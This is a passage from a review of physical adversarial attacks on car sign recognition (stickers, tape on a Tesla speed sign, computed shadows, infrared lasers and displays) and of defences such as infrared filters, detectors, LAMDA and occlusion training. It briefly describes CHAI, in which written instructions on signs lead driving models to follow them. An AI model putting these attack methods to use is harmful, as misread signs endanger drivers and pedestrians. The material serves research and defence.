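The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors. RP2 does better against these detectors than against its own target over the whole approach, perhaps because a few of the six were easy to fool at every distance and raised the average.

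The metric also reverses the ranking of hiding and faking attacks. Zhao and colleagues had designed a second SIB pattern, which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. In white-box tests averaged over distance, their hiding pattern was about three times as successful as the fake-sign pattern. Over the whole approach, the fake-sign pattern succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding pattern 45.1%. In transfer tests, the gap widened to 64.2% against 12.4%.

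These percentages are rough estimates because the formulas treat each chance as independent. The sticker, camera and light stay the same throughout an approach, so successes probably come in clusters. If the chances were perfectly correlated, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at one moment would also hide it on 90% of approaches, and a fake sign with a 10% chance of appearing at one moment would appear on only 10% of approaches. The results on the cars suggest that success depended little on chance. If every attack had an independent 13% chance of success on each drive, roughly what the metric gives for transfer attacks, there would be about 12 successes scattered over the 90 drives. Wang and colleagues recorded six, all in two combinations.

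Speed also affects how often these attacks succeed. A car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each second would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The slow driving on the roof therefore gave the cars extra chances to detect the sign, and the 6.67% may understate how often these attacks would work at ordinary speeds.

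### Fake signs on commercial systems

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their evidence about fake signs came from the formula and from tests on ordinary detectors. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang said that sign memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Later that year, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested fake signs on two commercial systems. Their method, DiffSign, uses a generator that makes pictures from a written description. It steers the generator towards pictures that YOLO v5 detects as a particular road sign but that lack the text or numbers by which people would recognise it. The results look like graffiti or a logo. When the researchers removed the part of the calculation that rewards detection, the success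 rate in digital tests fell to 0.9% for stop signs, so a vague resemblance to a sign does not alone explain why the pictures work.

The attack exploits the fact that people rely more than detectors on a sign's text. In a test with 100 people, 19% recognised a stop sign in pictures generated without the text, whereas the detector found one in 82%. The detector's rate fell further when the pictures lacked the sign's colour (69%) or shape (62%). In a second study with 121 people, 21% took DiffSign's pictures for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the pictures likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still notice something odd.

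One car displayed a 5 km/h limit in response to the fakes, and the other displayed a "Children Crossing" sign. Ma and colleagues drove past ten times in each scenario, with the picture either in front of the car or off to the side, and cleared the car's sign memory between runs. The overall success rate was 97%, which strongly supports the prediction that attacks transfer better when they fake a sign than when they hide one, although the tests covered only two cars on one sunny afternoon. In separate tests with a stop-sign fake, a detector reported a sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues expect sign memory to make up for this, but they did not test the cars in the dark.

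Getting a fake sign onto the display is also easier than making a car brake. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's fake sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the SIB fake caused none. A real detector recognised the SIB fake only from about 15 metres away and DiffSign's from as far as 30. Ma and colleagues think the shorter range left the simulated car too little time to react. A detection at either distance would count as a success under SysAA.

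### Tape on a 35 mph sign

An older test did affect a car's speed. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the security company McAfee on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with the EyeQ3 camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers first put four stickers, computed to fool their own classifier, on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye system misread it as 85. The error persisted as they removed stickers one by one. Eventually, they needed only a strip of black tape about two inches long that made the 3 look more like an 8.

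McAfee reports that its researchers' own classifier still labelled signs correctly when they covered part of a sign or put stickers in random places. Fooling that laboratory model took several carefully computed stickers, but the simplest attack worked on the commercial product. A car maker therefore can't assume that a commercial system is more robust than a laboratory model.

If the driver double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, the car took the misread limit as its target speed and began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but by McAfee's account the driver braked well before reaching the target. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, adds that the published clip ends with the car at 50 mph, and that the cruise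 control also responds to the car in front, so the tape would not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could make a person read 85 too, that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, and that autonomous cars would also use other data, such as maps. McAfee had already reported that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape, which partly answers the first point. Neither company cites a test of what drivers read from a moving car. Mobileye's objection has some merit, because the tape changed the shape of the digit, whereas RP2's stickers left the word "STOP" readable. But a driver who knows the road would probably doubt an 85 mph limit there, and the cruise control accepted it.

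McAfee told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019, and neither announced plans to fix it on the existing hardware. In a very limited test, a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera read the sign correctly. Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable system and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes may contain an EyeQ3. Nobody appeared to have tried the tape on the other makes.

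The formulas for hiding and faking signs don't cover how a car's memory handles a misread sign. If a car reads a sign as 35 from far away and 85 from nearby, the outcome depends on whether the later reading replaces the stored one. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work. If the later reading does replace the stored one, an attacker would need the wrong label only during the last part of the approach.

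Some experimental driving systems use models that read text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, misled such systems with written instructions on signs, succeeding in up to 81.8% of attempts on a driving model called DriveLM and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. The models read the words correctly but wrongly follow them, whereas the systems described above mistake one sign for another, miss a sign or detect one that isn't there.

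### What EU law requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets performance rules for intelligent speed assistance, a system that determines the speed limit and then warns a speeding driver or limits the car's speed. The regulation has applied since July 2022. The system must recognise a numerical speed limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it, or within 10 metres at speeds below 20 km/h. Test officials choose at least three different signs that are not in the car's map data, so a manufacturer can't pass this part of the test with a map alone.

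The rule's requirement applies by day and night, with dipped headlights where appropriate, and the only lighting condition it exempts is direct, blinding sunlight. However, it applies only if the sign has no significant damage, including fading and vandalism, and no part of it is covered by anything, such as leaves, snow or dirt. The driver must also have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, with no fog, heavy rain or snow affecting visibility. A car could therefore meet the standard and still misread a sign with tape on it or a branch in front of it.

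The system must also pass a road test of about 400 km, at least 15% of it in the dark. It must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. On a 400 km route with the minimum 60 km of darkness, a system could be wrong for 40 of those 60 km and still pass, provided it made no errors in daylight and met the 80% requirement on each type of road. The system can use maps too, so a pass doesn't show how well the camera reads signs at night.

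The system must warn the driver when it detects that the camera is blocked, unless the cause is temporary, such as sun glare. The regulation requires no such warning when a working camera misreads an altered sign. In the regulation's introduction, the European Commission acknowledges that vandalised or manipulated signs may give ambiguous information, and says that the driver is always responsible for obeying the speed limit.

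The same introduction describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable design, which agrees with Mobileye's argument for redundancy. But it also states that a numerical sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the car. This rule is necessary at roadworks, where the temporary sign is right and the map is out of date, but it means a manufacturer can't protect a car against fake signs simply by having it trust the map whenever the two disagree.

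## Light and shadow cast on road signs

A shadow or a beam of light can also make a classifier mislabel a road sign. Unlike a sticker, a strip of tape or a fake sign, it leaves nothing behind for someone to find and remove.

### What light does to the pixels

A shadow multiplies the brightness of the pixels it covers by a factor k below one, so the lettering stays visible, whereas an opaque sticker hides it. Suppose the white letters of a stop sign have a lightness of 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the red background 45. A shadow with k = 0.43 lowers these to about 39 and 19. The letters are still twice as light as the red around them, so a person can easily read them. But where the edge of the shadow crosses a letter, the lightness drops by 51, more than the difference of 45 between an unshaded letter and its background. The network therefore receives a strong edge that is not part of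 a stop sign's design.

A lamp adds light to a region instead, and coloured light also shifts the region's colour. A beam bright enough to raise the pixels to their maximum value hides the lettering, as a sticker would.

### The shadow study and what followed

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured 400 photographs of shadows to find a realistic value of k. On average, shaded areas had 43% of the lightness of unshaded ones, while the two colour channels kept 99% and 90% of their values. They therefore simulated a shadow by darkening a triangle on the sign without changing its colours.

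A search program then moved the triangle's corners to lower the network's confidence in the correct label, and stopped once the label changed. Researchers call this a black-box attack because the program uses only the network's output scores and the attacker doesn't need to know how the network works inside. Unlike in a transfer attack, the attacker must be able to query the target network.

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two network designs that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers, and left out signs that were already dark. With the darker shadow (k = 0.43), the attack succeeded on 98.2% of the American signs, after an average of 91 queries, and on 90.5% of the German signs, after an average of 127. With a fainter shadow (k = 0.7), it still succeeded on 72.7% of the American signs and 66.7% of the German ones.

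These values of k refer to lightness, which does not rise in proportion to light. The standard formula is L = 116 Y^(1/3) − 16, where Y is the light from the surface as a share of the light from perfect white. At k = 0.43, white paint with a lightness of 90 gives off about a seventh as much light as it does unshaded, a drop of 2.9 stops. At k = 0.7, the drop is only 1.3 stops. A mild shadow was therefore often enough to cause an error if it fell in the worst place the search could find. The success rates don't measure how often the shadows of ordinary trees and poles cause errors.

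The researchers also cast a computed shadow on a real 25 mph sign outdoors and filmed it while approaching. The network mislabelled all 220 frames, 95.9% of them as "Speed Limit 35". In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, it mislabelled 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four speed limit signs. As in the sticker study, the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in the outdoor video. Outdoor shadows move with the sun, and in a simulation with eight German signs, the wrong label lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes.

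As a defence, Zhong and colleagues retrained both networks with a random shadow on every training image, because searching for the worst shadow each time would have taken too long. The attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 59.1% on LISA-CNN and from 90.5% to 74.4% on GTSRB-CNN, while accuracy on clean signs dropped by less than 0.1 points. The attacker also needed about nine times as many queries on LISA-CNN and nearly four times as many on GTSRB-CNN. Adding random shadows takes little computation and helps, but the retrained networks still failed on most signs when the attacker could search for the worst shadow.

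Both networks were small and old even in 2022. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared attacks across several network designs and recommended testing new attacks on a broader range, including more robust general-purpose classifiers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues later took shadows computed on the two old networks and tested them on four newer ones. The newer networks correctly labelled 57% to 71% of the shaded German signs and 58% to 62% of the American ones. They were much less vulnerable to these transferred shadows than the old networks were to direct attack, but still made far more errors than on clean signs.

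*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended the shadow attack to Street View photographs of real signs. It also points out that the original method is limited in practice because it needs a separate outline of the area to be shaded for every image.

Since the lettering on a sign is still visible in shadow, software could try to remove the shadow before classification. But shadow-removal networks can also be attacked. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) describes an attack designed for these networks, which makes larger changes to the image outside the shadow than inside it.

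### Light that only the camera records

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car cameras leave the filter out to work better at night. Infrared light then appears in the picture as red, purple or magenta. Three studies from 2024 to 2026 used this light to attack sign recognition. All three used cameras without the filter, and they tested research models, not the software of a production car.

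In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) reflected an infrared laser off the sign and used a computer to choose the size, position and brightness of the spot. In their main indoor test, the attack succeeded in every trial against all eight combinations of sign and model. Its success rate was at least 90% with three other cameras. Outdoors, with the camera in a car moving at 5 to 13 km/h, the models misclassified at least 80.5% of frames.

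As a control, Sato and colleagues tried random spots, which fooled the stop-sign models in 0% to 20% of trials and the speed-limit models in 10% to 100%. Fooling the stop-sign models reliably therefore required the computed spot, but one speed-limit detector failed in every trial with random spots.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used an infrared lamp to project a pattern of small blocks, which let them choose in advance which wrong label the classifier would give. They tested ten patterns for each of five goals, such as making the classifier read a 100 km/h sign as 30. Every pattern worked indoors, and 80% to 100% worked outdoors. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the goal. Infrared light without a pattern did not change the label, so the pattern must have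 caused the errors.

In the most recent study, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning infrared display in front of a stop sign and tested 12 models at 5 to 20 metres. They chose the display's position using two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the small version of ConvNeXt. ResNet-50 mislabelled the sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and ConvNeXt in 41% to 100%. With the display spinning but its lights off, both classifiers labelled every frame correctly.

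The attack transferred less well at close range. Seven of the other ten models made no errors on the stop sign at 5 metres, although most failed at 15 and 20 metres. A car that updates its stored reading as it approaches might therefore still read the sign correctly. In a moving test at no more than 10 km/h, with a smaller display on a speed limit sign, the error rate ranged from 23% to 98% of frames across seven classifiers and five runs.

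### How the surrounding light limits the attacks

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Outline of Deception*, a paper on sticker attacks, that light-based attacks need special equipment and strict lighting conditions. Shadows and infrared lamps need opposite lighting conditions. If a sign receives direct light D and scattered light S, a shadow that blocks only the direct light leaves the fraction S/(D + S). This fraction is small in bright sun, so the shadow is dark, but under thick cloud it is close to one and the shadow is faint. Using several lamps also makes shadows fainter, because each lamp lights the shadows cast by the others. Zhong and colleagues name the need for a single strong light source as a main limitation.

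When an infrared lamp adds light B to surrounding light A, it brightens the region by a factor of 1 + B/A. This factor approaches one as the surroundings get brighter. Zimmer and colleagues simulated this effect for GTSRB-CNN. They measured the surrounding light in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface.

| Light on the sign | Attacks causing any wrong label | Attacks making a stop sign read as a chosen speed limit |
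|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 95.1% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 67.9% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 28.6% | 1.3% |

The physical tests went no higher than about 1,100 lux, and full daylight usually exceeds 10,000. The results therefore apply to night, dusk, deep shade and very dull days. A lamp of this strength would probably be too weak on an ordinary sunny road.

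A laser concentrates its light more, but it also has to suit the ambient light. A spot that Sato and colleagues computed for 100 lux worked on the stop sign up to 230 lux but was much less effective above that. On the speed limit sign it worked at every level up to 300 lux, probably because the spot stands out more against white than against red. With a spot computed for daylight and the laser closer to the sign, the attack also worked at 982 lux.

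The camera also records the spinning display's whole pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one rotation, so t ≥ 1/f, where t is the exposure time in seconds and f is the number of rotations per second. In bright light, a camera might expose for a thousandth of a second, and the display would have to spin at 60,000 revolutions per minute. Kühr and colleagues therefore rule out the attack in bright daylight. At night, with a pair of car headlights on the sign, the attack fooled ResNet-50 in every frame.

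### Filters and detectors

The simplest defence against infrared attacks is to put the camera's infrared filter back. Kühr and colleagues filmed their display using the same type of sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers mislabelled every image taken without the filter and none taken with it. Unlike a change to the model, the filter works against any pattern the attacker computes, because it stops the infrared light from reaching the sensor.

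Zimmer and colleagues consider filters impractical because they weaken the camera's night vision, including its view of lane markings, and add to the cost of every car. The trade-off is real, but neither team measured how many more errors a filtered camera would make at night. The number of exposed cars is also unclear. Sato and colleagues believe the cameras in Tesla's Model 3 lack the filter, but note that manufacturers seldom publish this information.

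Software can instead look for traces of the attack. Sato and colleagues' detector looks for the grainy texture of reflected laser light. It caught 96% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 6.7% of clean images. Kühr and colleagues' detector looks for a magenta fringe around overexposed areas. It caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. But the fringe depends on the sensor, so the method would need adjusting for each camera.

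Zimmer and colleagues detect their attack by counting the separate shapes in the picture of the sign, because the attack's pattern adds many. With this check, the attack succeeded on about 2% of images from a stationary camera but on 25.3% from a moving car, where distant signs are too small to divide into shapes reliably. They chose the cut-off for each setting on the same images they used to test it, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

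General defences were less effective. In simulation, smoothing the image or training on attacked images reduced the success rate of Zimmer and colleagues' attack from 95.2% to between 62% and 68%. Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image and offers a proof of correctness, gave false guarantees in at least 33.5% of their cases.

### LAMDA: training towards a description of the sign

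A detector built for one kind of light does not protect against another. MohajerAnsari and colleagues proposed a more general defence called LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment). It trains a classifier only on clean images and pushes the network's internal representation of each sign towards a written description of that sign. A shadow changes many pixels, but the sign still matches a description such as "octagonal red sign".

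Before training, a model that takes pictures and text as input (a vision-language model) writes one-sentence descriptions of the training signs. A text encoder then turns the descriptions and the short class names into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Averaging these vectors for each label c gives one description vector d_c and one name vector n_c, which stay fixed.

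During training, the backbone, the main part of the network, turns an image into a list of features. A small additional network, the adapter, converts the features into a vector t of the same kind as the text vectors. All these vectors have length one, so the product t·d_c measures how closely their directions agree. For an image with the correct label y, the alignment loss is

L_align = −log [ exp(t·d_y/τ) / Σ_c exp(t·d_c/τ) ]

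where τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are only two labels, τ is 0.1, and t has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct description and 0.6 to the wrong one. The correct description then gets a share of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.7, the share would be 50% and the loss 0.69. Training therefore moves the image's vector towards the correct description and away from the others.

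The prototype loss acts on the classifier's final scores. Ordinary training has a target of one for the correct label and zero for every other, as if confusing two speed limits were as bad as confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. LAMDA adds softer targets based on the similarity of the names:

q_c = σ(n_y·n_c/τ_p), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With τ_p at 0.5, for example, the correct name has a similarity of 1 to itself and a target of 0.88. A name with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.83, and one with 0.3 gets 0.65. The loss is smallest when the classifier's scores, passed through the same function σ after scaling, match these targets. Even a weakly related name gets a target above one half, so this loss alone would separate the labels poorly. The ordinary loss, L_CE, keeps the correct label clearly ahead. The total is

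L = L_CE + λL_align + μL_proto

and the researchers got the best overall results with λ and μ both set to 1. After training, they discard the adapter and the text vectors. What remains is a standard classifier that needs no extra computation in the car.

The two losses work much better together. With ResNet-18 on shaded German signs, the alignment loss alone raised accuracy by 3.0 points, the prototype loss alone by 4.9 and both by 12.5. When the researchers replaced the descriptions and names with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadow fell by 6.4 points instead of rising.

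### The comparison of ten methods

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared LAMDA with nine other defences on four backbones and two sets of signs. The three attacks were shadows, RP2 stickers and a "natural light" attack, which brightens part of the sign to imitate sunlight, headlights or reflections. LAMDA was the only method that improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, backbone and sign set. Its largest gains were 12.5 points under shadow and 13.2 under natural light. It also raised accuracy on clean signs in seven of eight cases and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other.

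The table gives accuracy under attack, first with ordinary training and then with LAMDA.

| Signs and backbone | Shadow | Natural light | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, ResNet-18 | 61.4% → 73.9% | 75.8% → 79.4% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| German, ResNet-34 | 56.7% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 76.1% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
| German, Swin-T | 71.1% → 74.4% | 75.6% → 76.6% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
| German, ViT-B/16 | 68.1% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 75.4% | 58.9% → 60.8% |
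| American, ResNet-18 | 61.6% → 66.3% | 48.4% → 50.9% | 51.5% → 55.1% |
| American, ResNet-34 | 58.4% → 64.8% | 42.3% → 55.5% | 56.8% → 64.6% |
| American, Swin-T | 60.5% → 65.1% | 40.8% → 52.1% | 53.0% → 55.1% |
| American, ViT-B/16 | 60.2% → 70.3% | 43.3% → 44.7% | 43.6% → 46.5% |

With LAMDA, the classifiers still mislabelled 24% to 35% of shaded signs and 45% to 55% of American signs under natural light. Even the 12.5-point gain removed only about a third of the errors in that test.

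Some of the gain may also come from better training in general. The two ResNets labelled only about 96% of clean German signs correctly without LAMDA and almost 100% with it. This can't explain the gains on American signs, where clean accuracy was already about 99%. The researchers appear to have trained one model per setting, 72 in all, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

The other defences often made classifiers more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Compressing the image as a JPEG raised ResNet-18's accuracy on stickered German signs by 8.7 points, twice LAMDA's gain, but lowered it by 11.8 points under shadow. Reducing the number of brightness levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 9.0 points against stickers but lowered it by 4.7 points under natural light. Such methods remove fine detail, which can disrupt a printed pattern. A shadow remains after the processing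 because it is large and smooth, while the classifier loses detail it could have used to recognise the sign.

The effects of other defences depended heavily on the backbone. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded American signs by 4.4 points but lowered ViT-B/16's by 37.8. Randomised smoothing, which combines the labels given to several noisy copies of an image, cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean American signs by 71.8 points. A loss that large suggests the noise was poorly matched to the network, so it is weak evidence against the method in general.

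MohajerAnsari and colleagues allowed only clean training data, so they didn't compare LAMDA with training on attacked images. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether LAMDA is better than adding random shadows to the training set, as Zhong and colleagues did. The two papers' results are not directly comparable, because Zhong and colleagues searched for new shadows against the retrained networks, whereas MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed every attack on the two old networks and transferred it. An attacker who could query a LAMDA classifier would probably find more damaging shadows, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks with direct access to future work. Their only physical test used stickers on one 35 mph sign, photographed from four distances. The four backbones labelled it correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with LAMDA.

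## Objects partly hidden by ordinary things

When an ordinary obstacle hides part of an object, the visible part may not be enough to identify the object, so a wrong label does not always indicate a flaw in the model. Researchers therefore measure how accuracy changes as more of the object is hidden, and some also test people on the same images for comparison.

### Road signs at seven levels of visibility

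In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) partly covered pictures of 30 UK road signs with an opaque rectangle, leaving 80, 70, 50, 30, 20 or 10% visible, and kept an uncovered copy of each. In one version the rectangle was placed randomly, as a tree or a van might block the view. In the other it rose from the bottom edge, as if a vehicle stood directly in front. They then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model from OpenAI, what each sign meant.

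Because the answers were free text, the study reports grades instead of accuracy. GPT-4o itself graded each answer from 0 to 10 against the researchers' description of the sign, and separately judged whether the answer and the description meant the same thing. The study collected 4,680 answers by prompting the model in four ways, with three runs of each.

| Visible share | Answers graded above 7 | Share of those that failed the test of equal meaning |
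|---|---|---|
| 100% | 217 of 360 (60%) | 22% |
| 80% | 319 of 720 (44%) | 32% |
| 70% | 283 of 720 (39%) | 28% |
| 50% | 205 of 720 (28%) | 27% |
| 30% | 54 of 720 (8%) | 63% |
| 20% | 66 of 720 (9%) | 55% |
| 10% | 37 of 720 (5%) | 54% |

Good answers became rare as visibility fell from 50% to 30%. Until the rectangle covered half the picture, grades fell faster when it was placed at random than when it rose from the bottom, because a rising rectangle leaves the text and symbols in the upper part of the sign visible for longer.

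When little of the sign was visible, even well-graded answers usually failed the test of equal meaning. That test was too strict. When the first author checked 49 answers, 17 that GPT-4o had rejected seemed correct, and none that it had accepted seemed wrong. The true error rates are therefore probably lower at every level. But the test was equally strict for uncovered signs, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain why the share more than doubled. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which did poorly on many signs even when nothing covered them.

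A car could rely less on such readings if its software could estimate how much of the sign was hidden. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that estimates how much of each sign is hidden and whether it is readable, and passes both estimates to the software that plans the car's movements.

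### A single number for the whole curve

A model may do well with 30% of the image covered and badly with 60%, so a comparison at one level can mislead. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, instead plot accuracy against the covered share and measure the area under the curve. They then divide by the accuracy on uncovered images, which gives the normalised area under the curve, or NAUC:

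NAUC = (1/A₀) × (1/n) × Σ (A_i + A_{i+1})/2

Here A_i is the accuracy at level i, A₀ is the accuracy with nothing covered, and the sum runs over the n steps between levels. The researchers raised the level from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%, so n was 20.

Suppose a model labels 80% of images correctly when they are uncovered, 60% when half of each image is covered, and 20%, by guessing, when all of it is covered. Its accuracy averages 70% over the first half of that range and 40% over the second, or 55% overall. Dividing 55% by the 80% accuracy on uncovered images gives an NAUC of 69%. A second model with accuracies of 40%, 36% and 20% at the same points averages 33%, which gives it a higher NAUC of 83% even though it is never more accurate than the first.

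van Woerden and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, a model that developers train to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the label whose text fits it best, so it can work without training on the particular objects. The pictures showed 18 kinds of military vehicle, and all the coverings were plain grey. Two were scattered, imitating rain and snow. Three were more solid: an edge sliding across the picture, six vertical bars, and squares removed from a grid.

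Scattered coverings did more harm than solid ones. The model PE-Core-L had an average NAUC of 61.3% for rain and snow and 78.9% for the solid coverings. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy dropped by 60 points under rain but by only 22 behind bars. Rain interrupts every feature of a vehicle, whereas the wide gaps between bars leave some features intact.

Further training on the vehicles shows why the normalisation needs care. Full retraining of a model called CLIPA-L raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 93.3%. Its average accuracy under snow, calculated by multiplying NAUC by clean accuracy, rose from 30% to 42%, even though its NAUC under snow fell from 54.0% to 44.5%. Retraining only a final layer was less useful. It raised clean accuracy to 84.0% but left average accuracy under snow at 30%, and with 30% of the picture covered the model did worse than before retraining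 (43.1% against 49.1%).

### People and models on the same images

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people on 23 kinds of object, such as parrots, tigers and fish, cropped from videos in which other things actually passed in front of them. Twenty people each labelled 200 photographs from a set of 552, and the researchers left out the two who did worst. The researchers trained the models for this task only on fully visible objects. The most accurate model was Swin, a transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures.

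| Share of the object hidden | People | Swin with Mixup | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| Up to half | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.6% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% | 58.7% |

People also made more errors as more of the object was hidden, so lost information must account for much of the models' decline. Each level had 184 photographs, so the gaps of 2.5 and 2.8 points between people and Swin amount to about five photographs each and could be due to chance. The set also excluded small and blurred objects. On the full test set, which includes them, the same Swin model labelled only 59.7% of the mostly hidden objects correctly. People were not tested on the full set, and the gap between people and Swin may be wider there.

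The shape of the covering made a clearer difference. Kassaw and colleagues asked new groups of people to label objects behind computer-drawn boxes, grids and slanted lines. With 70 to 90% of the picture covered, Swin was nearly as accurate as people when the covering was solid boxes, but the gap was about 9 points wider with grids and lines. Each of these tests had only five people and 250 photographs, but the result fits the finding for rain and snow. A fence or a leafy hedge is therefore likely to cause more errors than a parked van that hides the same amount.

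Colour seems to affect people and some networks in opposite ways. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew horizontal bars over about half of each of 80 photographs. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the background. They showed 165 people a barred picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and asked whether both showed the same kind of object. People answered correctly 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with background-coloured ones. A bar that matches the background can make the object look like several separate pieces.

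Older convolutional networks did worst with black bars and best with background-coloured ones, perhaps because the strong edges of a black bar disturb them more than the weaker edges of a bar that blends in. The models had to choose among 1,000 labels and people only between "same" and "different", so their accuracies are not comparable, but the ranking of the colours is.

### The early finding about missing patches

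Transformers divide a picture into square patches and calculate how much weight each patch should give to every other one. This seemed to make them very tolerant of occlusion when Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested them for *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. The team divided ImageNet pictures into 196 squares and blanked out some of them at random. With half the squares missing, a transformer called DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. A larger version, DeiT-B, labelled about 60% correctly with 80% of the squares missing and 37% with 90% missing.

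The test suited transformers because the blank squares coincided with the patches they use. With half the squares blanked, 98 patches remained intact. A chequerboard of single black pixels also hides half the picture, but it damages every patch. Kassaw and colleagues found that Swin fell further behind people when the covering squares were at most 4 pixels wide than when they were larger. Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide, and Kassaw and colleagues suspect that smaller squares contaminate patches the model could otherwise use.

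Newer tests still favour transformers, but not in every case. van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP that were both 34.8% accurate on clean pictures. Under snow, the transformer's NAUC was 60.0% and the convolutional network's was 38.2%. When a solid edge slid across the picture, the gap was much smaller, with the transformer at 74.8% and the convolutional network at 72.2%. In Kassaw and colleagues' benchmark, black boxes that hid up to half of the object cut the accuracy of ViT, an early transformer, from 80.0% to 36.7%. ResNet-50 lost four points, and DeiT, which has nearly the same design as ViT but a different training procedure, lost none. Training therefore probably explains much of the tolerance that Naseer and colleagues found.

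### Erasing parts of the training images

The simplest way to prepare a network for occlusion is to hide parts of its training images. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes a method that blanks out a square in each image, at a new random position every time the network sees that image. A network that recognises cats only by their heads will make errors whenever the square hides the head, and training then strengthens its response to the legs and fur.

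DeVries and Taylor first aimed the square at the regions that the network responded to most, but random positions worked just as well. Size mattered more than position. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with ten possible labels, the best square was 16 by 16, a quarter of the picture, and much larger squares left the network less accurate than no erasing. Letting the square hang over the edge was also essential, because it left some pictures almost whole. Similarly, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, replaced a random rectangle with random pixel values.

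DeVries and Taylor found that Cutout reduced one network's error rate from 3.87% to 3.08% on clean pictures. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested it on photographs of vehicles behind real obstacles. When 60 to 80% of the vehicle was hidden, Cutout raised the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from 63.0% to 75.3%. Pasting varied objects and textures over the training images raised it to 80.8%. These gains were large, but accuracy remained well below the 99% or more that the same networks achieved on fully visible vehicles.

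The fill used for the erased region also matters. King and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with black squares or with squares in a colour taken from the image, then tested it on pictures with colour-matched squares. Accuracy was 61.6% after training without erasing, 62.3% with black squares and 65.7% with coloured ones. The network seems to have learned to cope with the kind of covering it saw in training, and black squares prepared it poorly for coverings that blend into the scene.

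### Letting an occluder explain part of the image

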